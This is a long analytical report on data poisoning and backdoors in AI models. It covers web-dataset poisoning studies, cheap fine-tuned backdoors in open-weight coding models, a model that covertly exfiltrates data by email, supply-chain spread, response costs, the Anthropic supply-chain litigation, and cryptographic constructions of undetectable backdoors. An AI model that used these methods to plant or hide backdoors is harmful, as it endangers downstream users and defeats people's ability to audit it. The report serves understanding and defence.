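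In 2026, people who object to AI companies also began to organise attacks on training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August, describes a growing online movement that hopes to make future models useless by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. One project, Poison Fountain, which The Register reported on in January, asks website owners to serve AI companies' crawlers code containing subtle errors. The intent is certain because the campaigners announce it. No developer has reported that a model got worse as a result.

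Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, which may have encouraged such campaigns, but the finding supports them less than it seems to. Those documents taught a model one response to one rare trigger, and nothing else in the training data contradicted it. The protesters want models to get worse at everything, so they have to outweigh all the correct code a model learns from, and the share of bad data should matter again. Large models also tolerate a lot of random error in their training data. A small group could more plausibly plant a single odd behaviour than ruin a model, and the harm would fall on the model's users.

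### Demonstrations on web datasets

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can get material into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on ten datasets, each a list of links to images. Publishers of such lists do not distribute the images themselves because of cost, privacy and copyright, so users have to download them from the original websites. They sometimes do this years later, when an attacker may have bought some of the domains.

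The researchers calculated that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% (about 40,000 images) of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60 a year. To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, they bought six lapsed domains from each, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test whether this degree of control would be enough, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the data and trained an image model on the result. All 1,000 came from domains that anyone could have bought for a total of $1,000. The model misclassified a chosen picture in the intended way in 60% of cases.

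Wikipedia was the study's other target. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia releases at regular intervals. A malicious edit that is live when Wikipedia makes a copy stays in that copy, even if a volunteer removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, but they estimated from past editing records that an attacker with good timing could get at least 6.5% of malicious edits into the English copy. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were more exposed than the English one.

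The 6.5% is better understood as the chance that a single edit gets through than as the share of Wikipedia that somebody could actually corrupt. At that rate, an attacker would need to make about 3,800 edits within about a day to place 250 poisoned documents. Carlini and colleagues expect that editing limits and blocked accounts would keep an attacker far below the theoretical maximum.

After the researchers contacted the datasets' maintainers, six of the ten datasets added cryptographic hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool, though users have to turn it on. Three large datasets released after the study first appeared had no hashes. Two old collections of face photographs had included hashes for years, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection checked them.

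Checking hashes also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, about 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Requiring an exact match would therefore discard 62% of the available images. Most of the discarded images had presumably changed because a website resized or recompressed them. A looser hash would accept such changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool it.

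The researchers suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or delay each copy by a day to include volunteers' corrections. They estimated that a one-day delay would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness. Hashes and delays would do little to protect a general crawl of the web, because nobody holds a trusted original to compare it with and no editor reviews the changes.

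### Demonstrations on downloaded models

An attacker who alters and redistributes a finished model does not need access to anybody's training data. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, did this to an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, describes her two steps. She first fine-tuned the model to write code in a new style, which it kept even when told to revert to the old one. Ten training examples then made it regularly write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the victim's machine. The flaw also appeared in answers to new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. Larger models were easier to change than small ones.

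*This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) presented the result as evidence that someone can compromise such models without detection. The experiment is much stronger evidence that the attack costs little than that it is hard to detect. Antipov mentions no trigger, and a model that writes the same flaw on all sorts of requests is not backdoored in the sense used here. Its clean performance is worse, and a buyer who ran a security scanner over a sample of its code would have a good chance of noticing. The $100 also covers only the training, not the work of persuading anyone to install the altered copy.

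*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes something much closer to the backdoored coding assistant. A researcher there trained several open-weight models to insert malicious code only when someone asked them to change the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. The models inserted it in every kernel change and behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. Training each one took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor. To do harm, the code would still have to get past the kernel's human reviewers, who check changes more closely than most companies review their own software.

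Other demonstrations concern agents. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) criticised companies that run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers and assume that this keeps their data safe. Running a model locally stops its maker from seeing the prompts, but the model can still leak them if it has instructions to do so and a tool that sends messages. Kaplan, who leads AI security at the company Origin, built such a model. Antipov recounts that it acted as a drug development assistant while quietly sending out data through its email tool.

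Microsoft published two studies of poisoning and backdoor attacks in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) examines coding agents whose developers post-train them with material from other people. A poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights from which someone else can continue training) can lead the finished agent to run an attacker's code on the user's computer. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) examines an attack that needs no training data. The researchers showed that someone could backdoor a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up the network. They also found that advanced AI agents can spot such edits.

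Counts of "malicious models" on download sites can overstate how common model poisoning and backdoors are, because they often include files that contain an ordinary harmful program, which runs when somebody loads the model. The program is a danger to the person who downloads the file, but it is not something the model learned in training, so a scanner can look for it without testing how the model behaves.

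### How one poisoned model could spread

Developers adapt base models for their own purposes, so a compromised one could reach people who have never heard of it. There is no public record of a deliberately planted backdoor spreading this way. The path below is therefore hypothetical, though each step is common practice. It begins with a base model that has a backdoor triggered by one project's name and ends with the coding assistant.

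| Step | What the next organisation receives | What it usually cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes the base model | Weights and a description | Which documents the model learned from |
| A second group fine-tunes it for programming and uploads the result | New weights, usually with the base model's name | What was in the fine-tuning data |
| A volunteer combines it with another model and compresses it | A smaller file under a new name | Whether the file really comes from the models named |
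| A hosting company sells access to it | Answers over the internet | Which weights produce the answers |
| A software company builds a coding assistant on that service | A product with its own brand | That the base model is involved at all |

Information about the model's origin starts to disappear at the first step. According to *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article from the security company Trend Micro, open-source models often come with little information about their origin, training data or contributors. The third step does the most harm to verification. A hash or digital signature from the original developer can prove that a file is unchanged, but every fine-tuned or compressed copy is a changed file. Image datasets had the same problem when harmless resizing broke their hashes. Whoever makes the new copy can sign it, but that signature identifies only the last person to handle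 the model.

The backdoor may well get weaker, as the password-stealing one did in experiments by Zhan and colleagues, but nobody has measured how much of it remains after fine-tuning, merging and compression in sequence.

Poison can also enter midway through the supply chain. Many people share a fine-tuned model as an adapter, a small file of changes to apply to a base model that the user already has. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, backdoored an adapter for a small model that detected prompt injection by poisoning a small fraction of the training examples. The adapter kept its normal accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A company could therefore start with a clean base model with a valid signature and install the backdoor itself by adding a security filter. Lelle trained the backdoor to respond to a reference to one RFC, a numbered internet standards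 document, but it responded to a reference to any RFC. This gives an attacker more ways to activate the backdoor, but also makes it more likely that someone will activate it by accident.

A company can fail to disclose the base model behind its product without any bad intent. When Cursor announced its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechCrunch reported that a user found the base model's name and Cursor then confirmed it. Nobody has suggested that Kimi K2.5 is poisoned. But if someone found a backdoor in a popular base model, its developer would have no list of the products built on it, and many affected customers would not know that a warning applied to them.

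Semgrep compares this with a compiler (a program that turns source code into a runnable program) that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture. It secretly inserted a backdoor into whatever it compiled, including later versions of itself, and reading the source code would not have revealed it. Semgrep concludes that buyers need independent auditors because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply on a security blog, accepts the call for independent checks but rejects the reasoning. It argues that the main issue is integrity, so buyers should ask for a certified record of a model's ancestry, training that others can repeat, and files that reveal any tampering. Such records would fill many of the gaps in the table, but like a signature, they cannot rule out poison in the original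 training data.

### What incident records cannot show

A lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety for backdoors than for most crimes, because a working backdoor gives nobody a reason to complain. A programmer who uses a backdoored coding model gets code that runs but contains a security flaw. If an intruder later exploits the flaw, investigators will probably trace the breach no further than the faulty line, which looks like an ordinary mistake by a person or a machine.

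How much we can infer from the absence of reports depends on how often people would discover and report a working backdoor. Suppose, for illustration, that they report one in a hundred. If 50 were in use, the chance of no reports would be 0.99^50, or about 61%. With 300 in use, it would be about 5%. An empty record would therefore be compatible with dozens of backdoors, but many hundreds would be unlikely. If people reported one in ten, more than about 30 would be unlikely.

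People sometimes discover well-hidden backdoors in conventional software. In March 2024 an engineer found one in XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include, after noticing that logins took half a second too long and tracing the delay to the code responsible. Someone who notices a strange answer from a model has no comparable way to trace it to its cause.

Strange answers are also common and usually have harmless causes. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that certain odd strings made OpenAI's models behave bizarrely. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT replied with the word "distribute". From outside, this looks just like a backdoor, because a rare string reliably triggers unrelated behaviour. The models had probably never learned to handle the string, a Reddit username that had its own entry in their vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in their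 training text.

Carlini and colleagues searched for real attacks on image datasets. In LAION-400M, about 175 million images had changed within months of the dataset's release, but none of the domains they sampled looked malicious. In a smaller dataset, one domain fit the pattern of an attack because it had a new owner and served different images. The owner turned out to be a domain-name speculator who returned an advertisement for every image request. The researchers could rule out an attack because they had kept the original images, which someone investigating a downloaded model rarely has.

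## What a backdoor costs its owner

No backdoor has been publicly confirmed, so nobody has been able to calculate what one costs. An estimate has to draw on computing prices, court records and what happened to companies after other security failures. The cost depends on who the owner is. The developer of a base model may have to train it again. A software company that built a coding assistant on that model can change supplier, but it still has to deal with all the code the assistant has written.

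### Kinds of damage

A backdoor first harms the people who rely on the model's output. With the coding assistant, these are the customers whose software now contains the attacker's flaw. In medicine, the harm could be physical. Hershkovitz cites the 2018 warfarin experiment to argue that small, targeted changes to biomedical data can misdirect a clinical model, with consequences for patients' lives. The researchers worked on a dataset and treated no patients, so the experiment is evidence only of possible harm.

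Some damage remains after a backdoored model is switched off. If a bank's loan-screening model approves any application containing a planted phrase, switching it off does not recover the money already lent. The victim may also be someone other than the model's owner. Cina and colleagues imagine a company that sends people spam containing a competitor's name until their spam filters learn to discard the competitor's real mail. The competitor then loses sales because of filters it doesn't own and can't inspect.

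| Damage | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to users | An intruder exploits a flaw that the coding assistant wrote | Argued from experiments |
| Wrong decisions already acted on | A bank has paid out loans that a backdoored model approved | Argued only |
| Repair | The developer trains the model again | Computing cost can be calculated, other costs unknown |
| Legal exposure | A regulator fines the owner for failing to report | Argued from the wording of laws |
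| Lost contracts | A government removes a supplier it distrusts | One documented case, without a backdoor |
| Lost trust | Customers and investors leave after the news | Measured for data breaches and AI failures, not for backdoors |

Other security incidents give a rough idea of how the costs of backdoors might be distributed. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) cites a 2016 analysis of more than 12,000 cyber events, which found an average cost of $6 million but a median of $170,000. If backdoors follow the same pattern, most would cost their owners little, and a few would account for most of the total cost.

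### Responding to a discovery

Suppose a customer reports that a coding assistant keeps writing the same flaw into files that mention a particular project. With ordinary software, the developer would find the faulty lines, correct them and send everyone an update. Every stage of this response is harder with a model.

The owner first has to confirm the report by running the same prompts with and without the project's name. A few tries are enough if the flaw appears in 96% of the triggered answers. At 7%, the rate that survived clean training in one experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the owner needs 42 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A clear result still does not prove that anyone planted the behaviour, because odd reactions to rare strings can arise by accident. In ordinary software, engineers can usually find the lines responsible for a flaw and the account that added them.

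The next step is to withdraw the model. Its owner can switch off a hosted model in minutes, but every product that depends on it then stops working, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) indicates how long an orderly withdrawal can take. In February 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the model Claude. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, gave its units 180 days. An organisation that needed that long to remove a backdoored model would have to choose between running it for months and doing without it.

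The owner must then trace what the model has already done. Suppose the assistant wrote 200,000 code changes before anyone noticed, and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each. Checking them all would take about 33,000 hours, or 17 people working for a year. If the company knows the trigger and only 1,000 of the changes involve the project, checking them would take about 170 hours. But this requires records of prompts and answers, which a model's developer may not have. According to the California court, Anthropic cannot see the Department of War's prompts to Claude, so only the customer could do the tracing. Other models may also have been trained on some of the assistant's code, and their owners would need to start their own search.

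Going back to an earlier version, the usual quick fix for faulty software, may not remove a backdoor, because the earlier model may have learned from much of the same data. The owner therefore has to find out when the poisoned data was added, which usually means finding the data itself. An older model also behaves differently on ordinary requests, so the owner has to retest it with the prompts and tools built around the newer one.

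If no clean version exists, the developer has to make one. In the California case, both sides accepted that nobody can update a deployed Claude model like conventional software, and that Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. A developer can try to train the backdoor out of the existing weights, but Hershkovitz describes methods for repairing a poisoned model as immature and costly. Training from scratch is more reliable only if the developer has found the poisoned data, because retraining on the same data would probably plant the backdoor again.

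Finally, the owner has to notify the people affected, but a developer of open-weight models has no list of who they are. A useful warning also has to describe the trigger so that customers can search their records for it, but anyone who learns the trigger can use the backdoor in every copy still running. Software companies reduce this danger by releasing a patch when they announce a flaw, but a model developer may need months of retraining before it has a fix to release.

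### The price of retraining

The computing cost of a training run is easy to estimate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token: two to produce the model's prediction and four to work out how the weights should change. For the largest model in the 250-document study, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, that gives

6 × (13 × 10^9) × (260 × 10^9) ≈ 2 × 10^22 operations.

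An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at the precision common in training. In practice a training run achieves perhaps 40% of that. One chip would therefore need roughly 14,000 hours to complete the run, which would cost about $35,000 at a rental price of $2.50 an hour. A group of 256 chips could finish it in less than three days.

Leading developers do not publish how much computing they use, so any figure for a current model is approximate. The table uses two reference points. California's law on frontier AI applies above 10^26 operations, and the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26. The table applies the same chip, efficiency and price to both, and adds a small fine-tuning job for comparison.

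| Training run | Operations | H100 hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 7B model on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 | 3 | $7 |
| Training the 13B model from scratch | 2 × 10^22 | 14,000 | $35,000 |
| A model at California's threshold | 10^26 | 70 million | $175 million |
| A model on the scale of Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 350 million | $880 million |

With 100,000 chips, the last of these runs would take almost five months. The cost is proportional to the rental price, so at $4 an hour it would be $1.4 billion. A developer with its own newer chips would probably pay less, but the table leaves out staff, failed runs, safety testing and the sales lost while the model is unavailable.

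The cost depends far more on the stage at which the poison entered than on any of these adjustments. A company that fine-tuned a model on a poisoned dataset can return to the clean base model, drop the dataset and repeat the fine-tuning for a few dollars. Its main expense is reviewing the code the assistant wrote. If the poison was in the pretraining data of a leading model, the developer may lose the whole training run.

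The full price of a new training run may overstate what a backdoor costs its owner. Leading developers replace their models often, and a developer that found a backdoor late in a model's life could release the next model early. This would help only if the next model was not trained on the same poisoned data or built from the same pretrained weights.

### Reputation after breaches and AI failures

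A damaged reputation could cost the owner more than any of this, but nobody appears to have measured that loss for a proven backdoor. The closest evidence comes from data breaches and failures of AI products.

Researchers usually study such incidents by looking at share prices. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market and compare this with what happened around the announcement:

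abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return),

where α and β come from the period before the announcement. If a company's shares would normally have risen by 1% but fell by 0.5%, the abnormal return is −1.5%. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) cautions that this method measures what investors expect an incident to cost, which may differ from what it does cost. The method also misses every breach that a company never announced.

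Maréchal and colleagues applied it to cyber incidents that news services reported between 2012 and 2022. On average, the companies' shares did about 0.89% worse than expected, which would amount to $277 billion in lost market value over the period. But the affected companies were often similar, so their shares tended to move together, and incidents also made prices more volatile. Once they allowed for both, the average loss was no longer statistically significant. They argue that earlier studies, which mostly found a clear effect, had overlooked these problems.

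Incidents that exposed data were an exception, with an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. These figures imply companies worth well over $100 billion, so the dollar amount is a poor guide to a typical firm's loss. Losses in the health sector averaged 5.2%. Ransomware attacks, which lock up a company's files until it pays, had no clear effect on share prices. Investors seem to care more about what happened to customers' information than about the intrusion. If the same is true of backdoors, one that leaked passwords would hurt its owner's share price more than one that wrote poor code.

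The evidence on customers is also mixed. One study in the review by Maréchal and colleagues found that after data breaches, banks lost deposits and other companies lost sales. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no evidence that revenue fell at Home Depot, an American hardware chain, after it disclosed a breach. But Home Depot is a single retailer, and many of its customers may have had no equally convenient shop nearby. *Do data breaches damage reputation?* (2021) reports that the reputational capital of 45 companies, an estimate of what a good name is worth to a firm, rose by 26–29% after an average breach but fell by 5–9% after the largest and most prominent ones. It is hard to believe that an average breach caused such a rise, and the companies may have been growing for other reasons. The fall after the largest breaches is more plausible, and it suggests that publicity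 matters a great deal.

Studies of AI failures are closer to the subject but provide weaker evidence. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' market value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger effect, an average short-term loss of 21.04%, but it covers only five American firms. Four losses of 5% and one of 85% would give about the same average. The five firms also had a higher risk of bankruptcy than firms without AI incidents, but perhaps struggling firms are more likely to have such incidents.

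The breach studies may understate the loss to a model developer. Stealing card numbers from a hardware chain doesn't affect the goods it sells, but a backdoor is a fault in the product itself, so customers of a company whose main product is the model have more reason to leave. The studies are a better guide for a company that merely uses the model, since it can blame its supplier and switch to another. Share prices would also be a limited measure of a developer's loss, because many developers are private companies or small parts of much larger ones.

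Investors may mark a company down before anything has gone wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, model the value V of a company that uses AI as

V = (π − pL) / (r + λ),

where π is the cash flow the company expects in a normal year, p the chance of a damaging AI incident, L the loss if one happens, r the return investors would otherwise require, and λ the extra return they demand for bearing this risk. Take a company with π = 100 and r = 8%, which would be worth 1,250 without the risk. A 1% chance of losing 100 lowers its value by 1%. If investors also demand an extra 0.2 percentage points of return, its value falls by 3.4% in total. Fear of a rare event can therefore cost a company more than the event's expected loss.

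To test the model, Ceccarelli and Wang looked at share prices around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which drew attention to the benefits and dangers of AI. They ranked companies by their existing environmental, social and governance ratings. Over about two weeks, shares in the lowest-rated fifth did 2.9% worse than expected, while those in the highest-rated fifth did 1.0% better. The difference was largest among companies with high exposure to AI and was most closely linked to their scores for privacy and data security. Analysts' profit forecasts did not diverge in the same way, so Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors were demanding a higher return for the risk. Their sample leaves out technology companies, so the result applies to firms that adopt AI, not those that develop it. None of the companies had suffered a backdoor, and the ratings did not measure whether a firm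 checks its models for one.

### When suspicion is enough

A model's owner can also lose business even if the model has no backdoor, because the owner cannot easily prove that the model is clean. Hershkovitz points out that poison can stay dormant until a crisis, which leaves defenders unsure whether they can trust a model in the meantime.

Anthropic's dispute with the US government is a limited analogy. The Department of War wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. It argued in a memorandum, among other things, that Claude would be a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

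On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and it did not dispute that Anthropic has no access to a model once the department has deployed it.

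That last point addresses only part of the memorandum's concern. In ordinary computer security, a backdoor is a hidden way into a system, so a supplier without access has none, but a backdoor in a model's weights works without any connection to the supplier. The court also observed that the department can test every model before use, and that its records contained no explanation of why such tests would fail to find a hidden bias. Ordinary tests can easily miss a rare trigger, but this is true of every supplier's models, so it is not a reason to exclude one particular supplier.

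A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges held on 25 September that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. They cited restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into Claude, which had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked. They also cited a dispute over the model's use in a military operation, which had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas had raised the concern at the May hearing that "the model is still unpredictable".

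The judges disagreed mainly about intent. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that manipulation does not require bad motives, so the department could act on Anthropic's conduct whatever its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for every company selling to the national security sector. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November.

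The California ruling also records some of the commercial damage. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had fears or doubts about dealing with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic's own forecast was that it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026, if the measures stood in full. A preliminary court order in March had limited the immediate effects.

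The analogy is limited because nobody claimed to have found a backdoor. The customers were also reacting to a government ban, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do if they only had doubts about the model. But the appeals ruling suggests that a powerful buyer can exclude a supplier without proving a fault in the model or an intention to cause harm. A supplier whose model was suspected of containing a backdoor would have even more trouble, since it could not settle the matter by changing a contract.

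### Legal duties and insurance

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks on their training data or on the pretrained components they use. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, but usually not ordinary coding assistants.

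This duty is not yet in force. An amending law has moved its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 15 is in section 2. Once Article 15 applies, its words "where appropriate" will leave room for argument about which defences a company needs.

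Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours. Many backdoors would not meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers unauthorised changes to a model's weights only if they lead to death or bodily injury, and other harm mainly if it is catastrophic. A backdoor that made a coding assistant write insecure code for one company would probably not qualify.

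Older laws may matter more than AI-specific ones. Every US state requires companies to tell people when a breach may have exposed their personal data, according to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* A backdoor that sent out customer records could trigger that duty, whatever the state's rules on AI. Customers could also sue for breach of contract or negligence, though a court would have to decide how much checking was reasonable when no available test can prove that a model has no backdoor.

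Legal duties that begin when a company finds a backdoor may discourage it from looking. An owner that scans its model may get an alarm, probably a false one, and then has to investigate, keep records and perhaps explain later why it went on selling the model, while an owner that never scans has nothing to report. No study has measured how often this stops companies from looking. The EU's approach may weaken the incentive. Article 15 calls for measures to detect poisoning, so failing to look could itself break the law.

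The Home Depot result casts doubt on one rationale for disclosure laws, which is that companies will improve their security because they fear bad publicity will lose them customers. If customers rarely leave after a disclosure, companies have less reason to hide a backdoor but also less reason to pay for defences against one.

Insurance covers some of these costs, but unevenly. In October 2024, the insurer AXA XL introduced an extension to its cyber policies that covers data poisoning, among other risks, for companies that build their own generative AI models. However, since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses from the data company Verisk to general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to other people. These clauses exclude harm arising from generative AI.

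An ordinary cyber insurance policy may not make clear whether it covers a backdoor. Such policies typically pay after a security failure or an intrusion into the policyholder's systems, but an attacker can plant a backdoor without breaking in, by publishing poisoned pages and waiting for a developer to collect them. Even if the insurer accepts the claim, the policy may cover investigators, lawyers and restoring lost data but not training a new model. Insurers also have no record of confirmed backdoors on which to base prices, so explicit cover may come with a low limit or a high premium.

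## Mathematical results on backdoors

For some kinds of model, no practical test can prove to buyers that a model is free of backdoors before they use it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this with tools from cryptography. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret backdoor key. With the key, it can find a slight change that will get any application approved, such as different final digits in the amount requested. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

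### A trigger that nobody else can produce

Anyone who learns a backdoor's fixed trigger, such as a sticker or a project's name, can use it. Goldwasser and colleagues avoided this drawback by replacing the fixed trigger with a digital signature, the technique a phone uses to check that an update comes from its manufacturer.

A signature scheme has two keys. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature, a string of digits that is valid for only one message. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but neither that key nor signatures on other messages help anyone produce a signature for a new message.

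The attacker adds a signature checker to a finished classifier. The backdoored model then handles each input as follows:

1. It treats the main content of the input as a message, and some unimportant details, such as the final digits of numbers, as a possible signature.
2. The checker uses the public key to test whether the signature fits the message.
3. If it does not fit, as with practically every ordinary input, the original classifier's answer stands.
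4. If it fits, the checker replaces that answer with the one the attacker wants.

The attacker gets a loan approved by signing the application with the secret key and writing the signature into its unimportant details. Every application needs its own signature, so a bank clerk who saw a hundred doctored applications still could not make another.

A tester who can only send inputs and read answers would have to guess a valid signature. Designers of common schemes aim to make forgery take about 2^128 operations, which would take a computer doing a billion billion operations a second about ten trillion years. A tester sending random prompts would eventually include the project name that triggers the coding assistant's backdoor, but could not feasibly send enough to include a valid signature.

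For someone who can only query the model, "undetectable" means that no efficient method can tell the backdoored model from the original. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

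This backdoor works in any classifier, but an expert who reads the weights might recognise the checker. Even then, the expert could not find an input that triggers it. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that standard training leaves its weights unchanged. A company would notice if its fine-tuning had no effect, so an attacker would presumably protect only the checker this way.

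*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working cryptographic backdoor for image classifiers. The backdoor's main drawback is that checking signatures takes a lot of computation, which might make the model suspiciously slow.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

A buyer who downloads a model can examine its weights as well as query it. A backdoor that escapes this buyer is harder to build, because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, anyone with the full model can also run every test that needs only queries. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for a simple type of model called random Fourier features, which computes

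h(x) = sign[ Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ].

Here x is the input, written as a list of numbers. The sign of the sum is the decision, for example plus for approval and minus for refusal. Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers, and each bᵢ is a random shift. Training sets only the wᵢ.

The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data but draws the gᵢ from a rigged source. The numbers look random, but for a secret list k, every product gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and the model approves an application it would have refused.

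To detect the tampering, an inspector must notice that the numbers line up in one secret direction. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient method can do this, even with all the weights and the training data, if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues also built a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, a common type, under a different assumption.

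The cosine backdoor is weaker than the signature one in other respects. Anyone who sees an application before and after doctoring can subtract one from the other to get the key, k, which works on every other application. The backdoor also gives the attacker little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the backdoor's own. The tampering is provably well hidden, but an attacker could do as much damage with an evasion attack on a clean model.

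### What the attacker has to control

In both constructions the attacker is the trainer, or someone else who can alter the model directly. The signature backdoor requires changes to the finished network, and the cosine backdoor requires control of the random numbers used in training. A bank could require the company to use the bank's data and prove that it followed an agreed procedure, and still receive a backdoored model if the bank did not check the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply these numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly, and that the trainer prove cryptographically that it ran the procedure correctly. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The proof also does not help a buyer who relies on the trainer's expertise to choose the procedure.

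An attacker who can only publish web pages controls neither the network nor the random numbers. Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor, but they did not show that the backdoor is undetectable. A signature backdoor seems out of reach for such an attacker, because the model would have to learn from examples how to verify signatures, which is far harder than memorising a response to a phrase. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning would usually be detectable, since existing methods can find statistical traces that poisoned examples leave in a network. Their suspicion is based on known methods rather than a proof, so it remains open whether someone who only adds data can plant a provably undetectable backdoor.

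The proofs in the 2022 paper establish that some backdoors escape every efficient test, but not how many real backdoors would. Its conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible is therefore easy to read too broadly. The proofs give a company with a coding assistant a reason to care who trained the model and who has handled the weights since, but not a reason to give up looking for poisoned data from the web.

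### Deeper networks and language models

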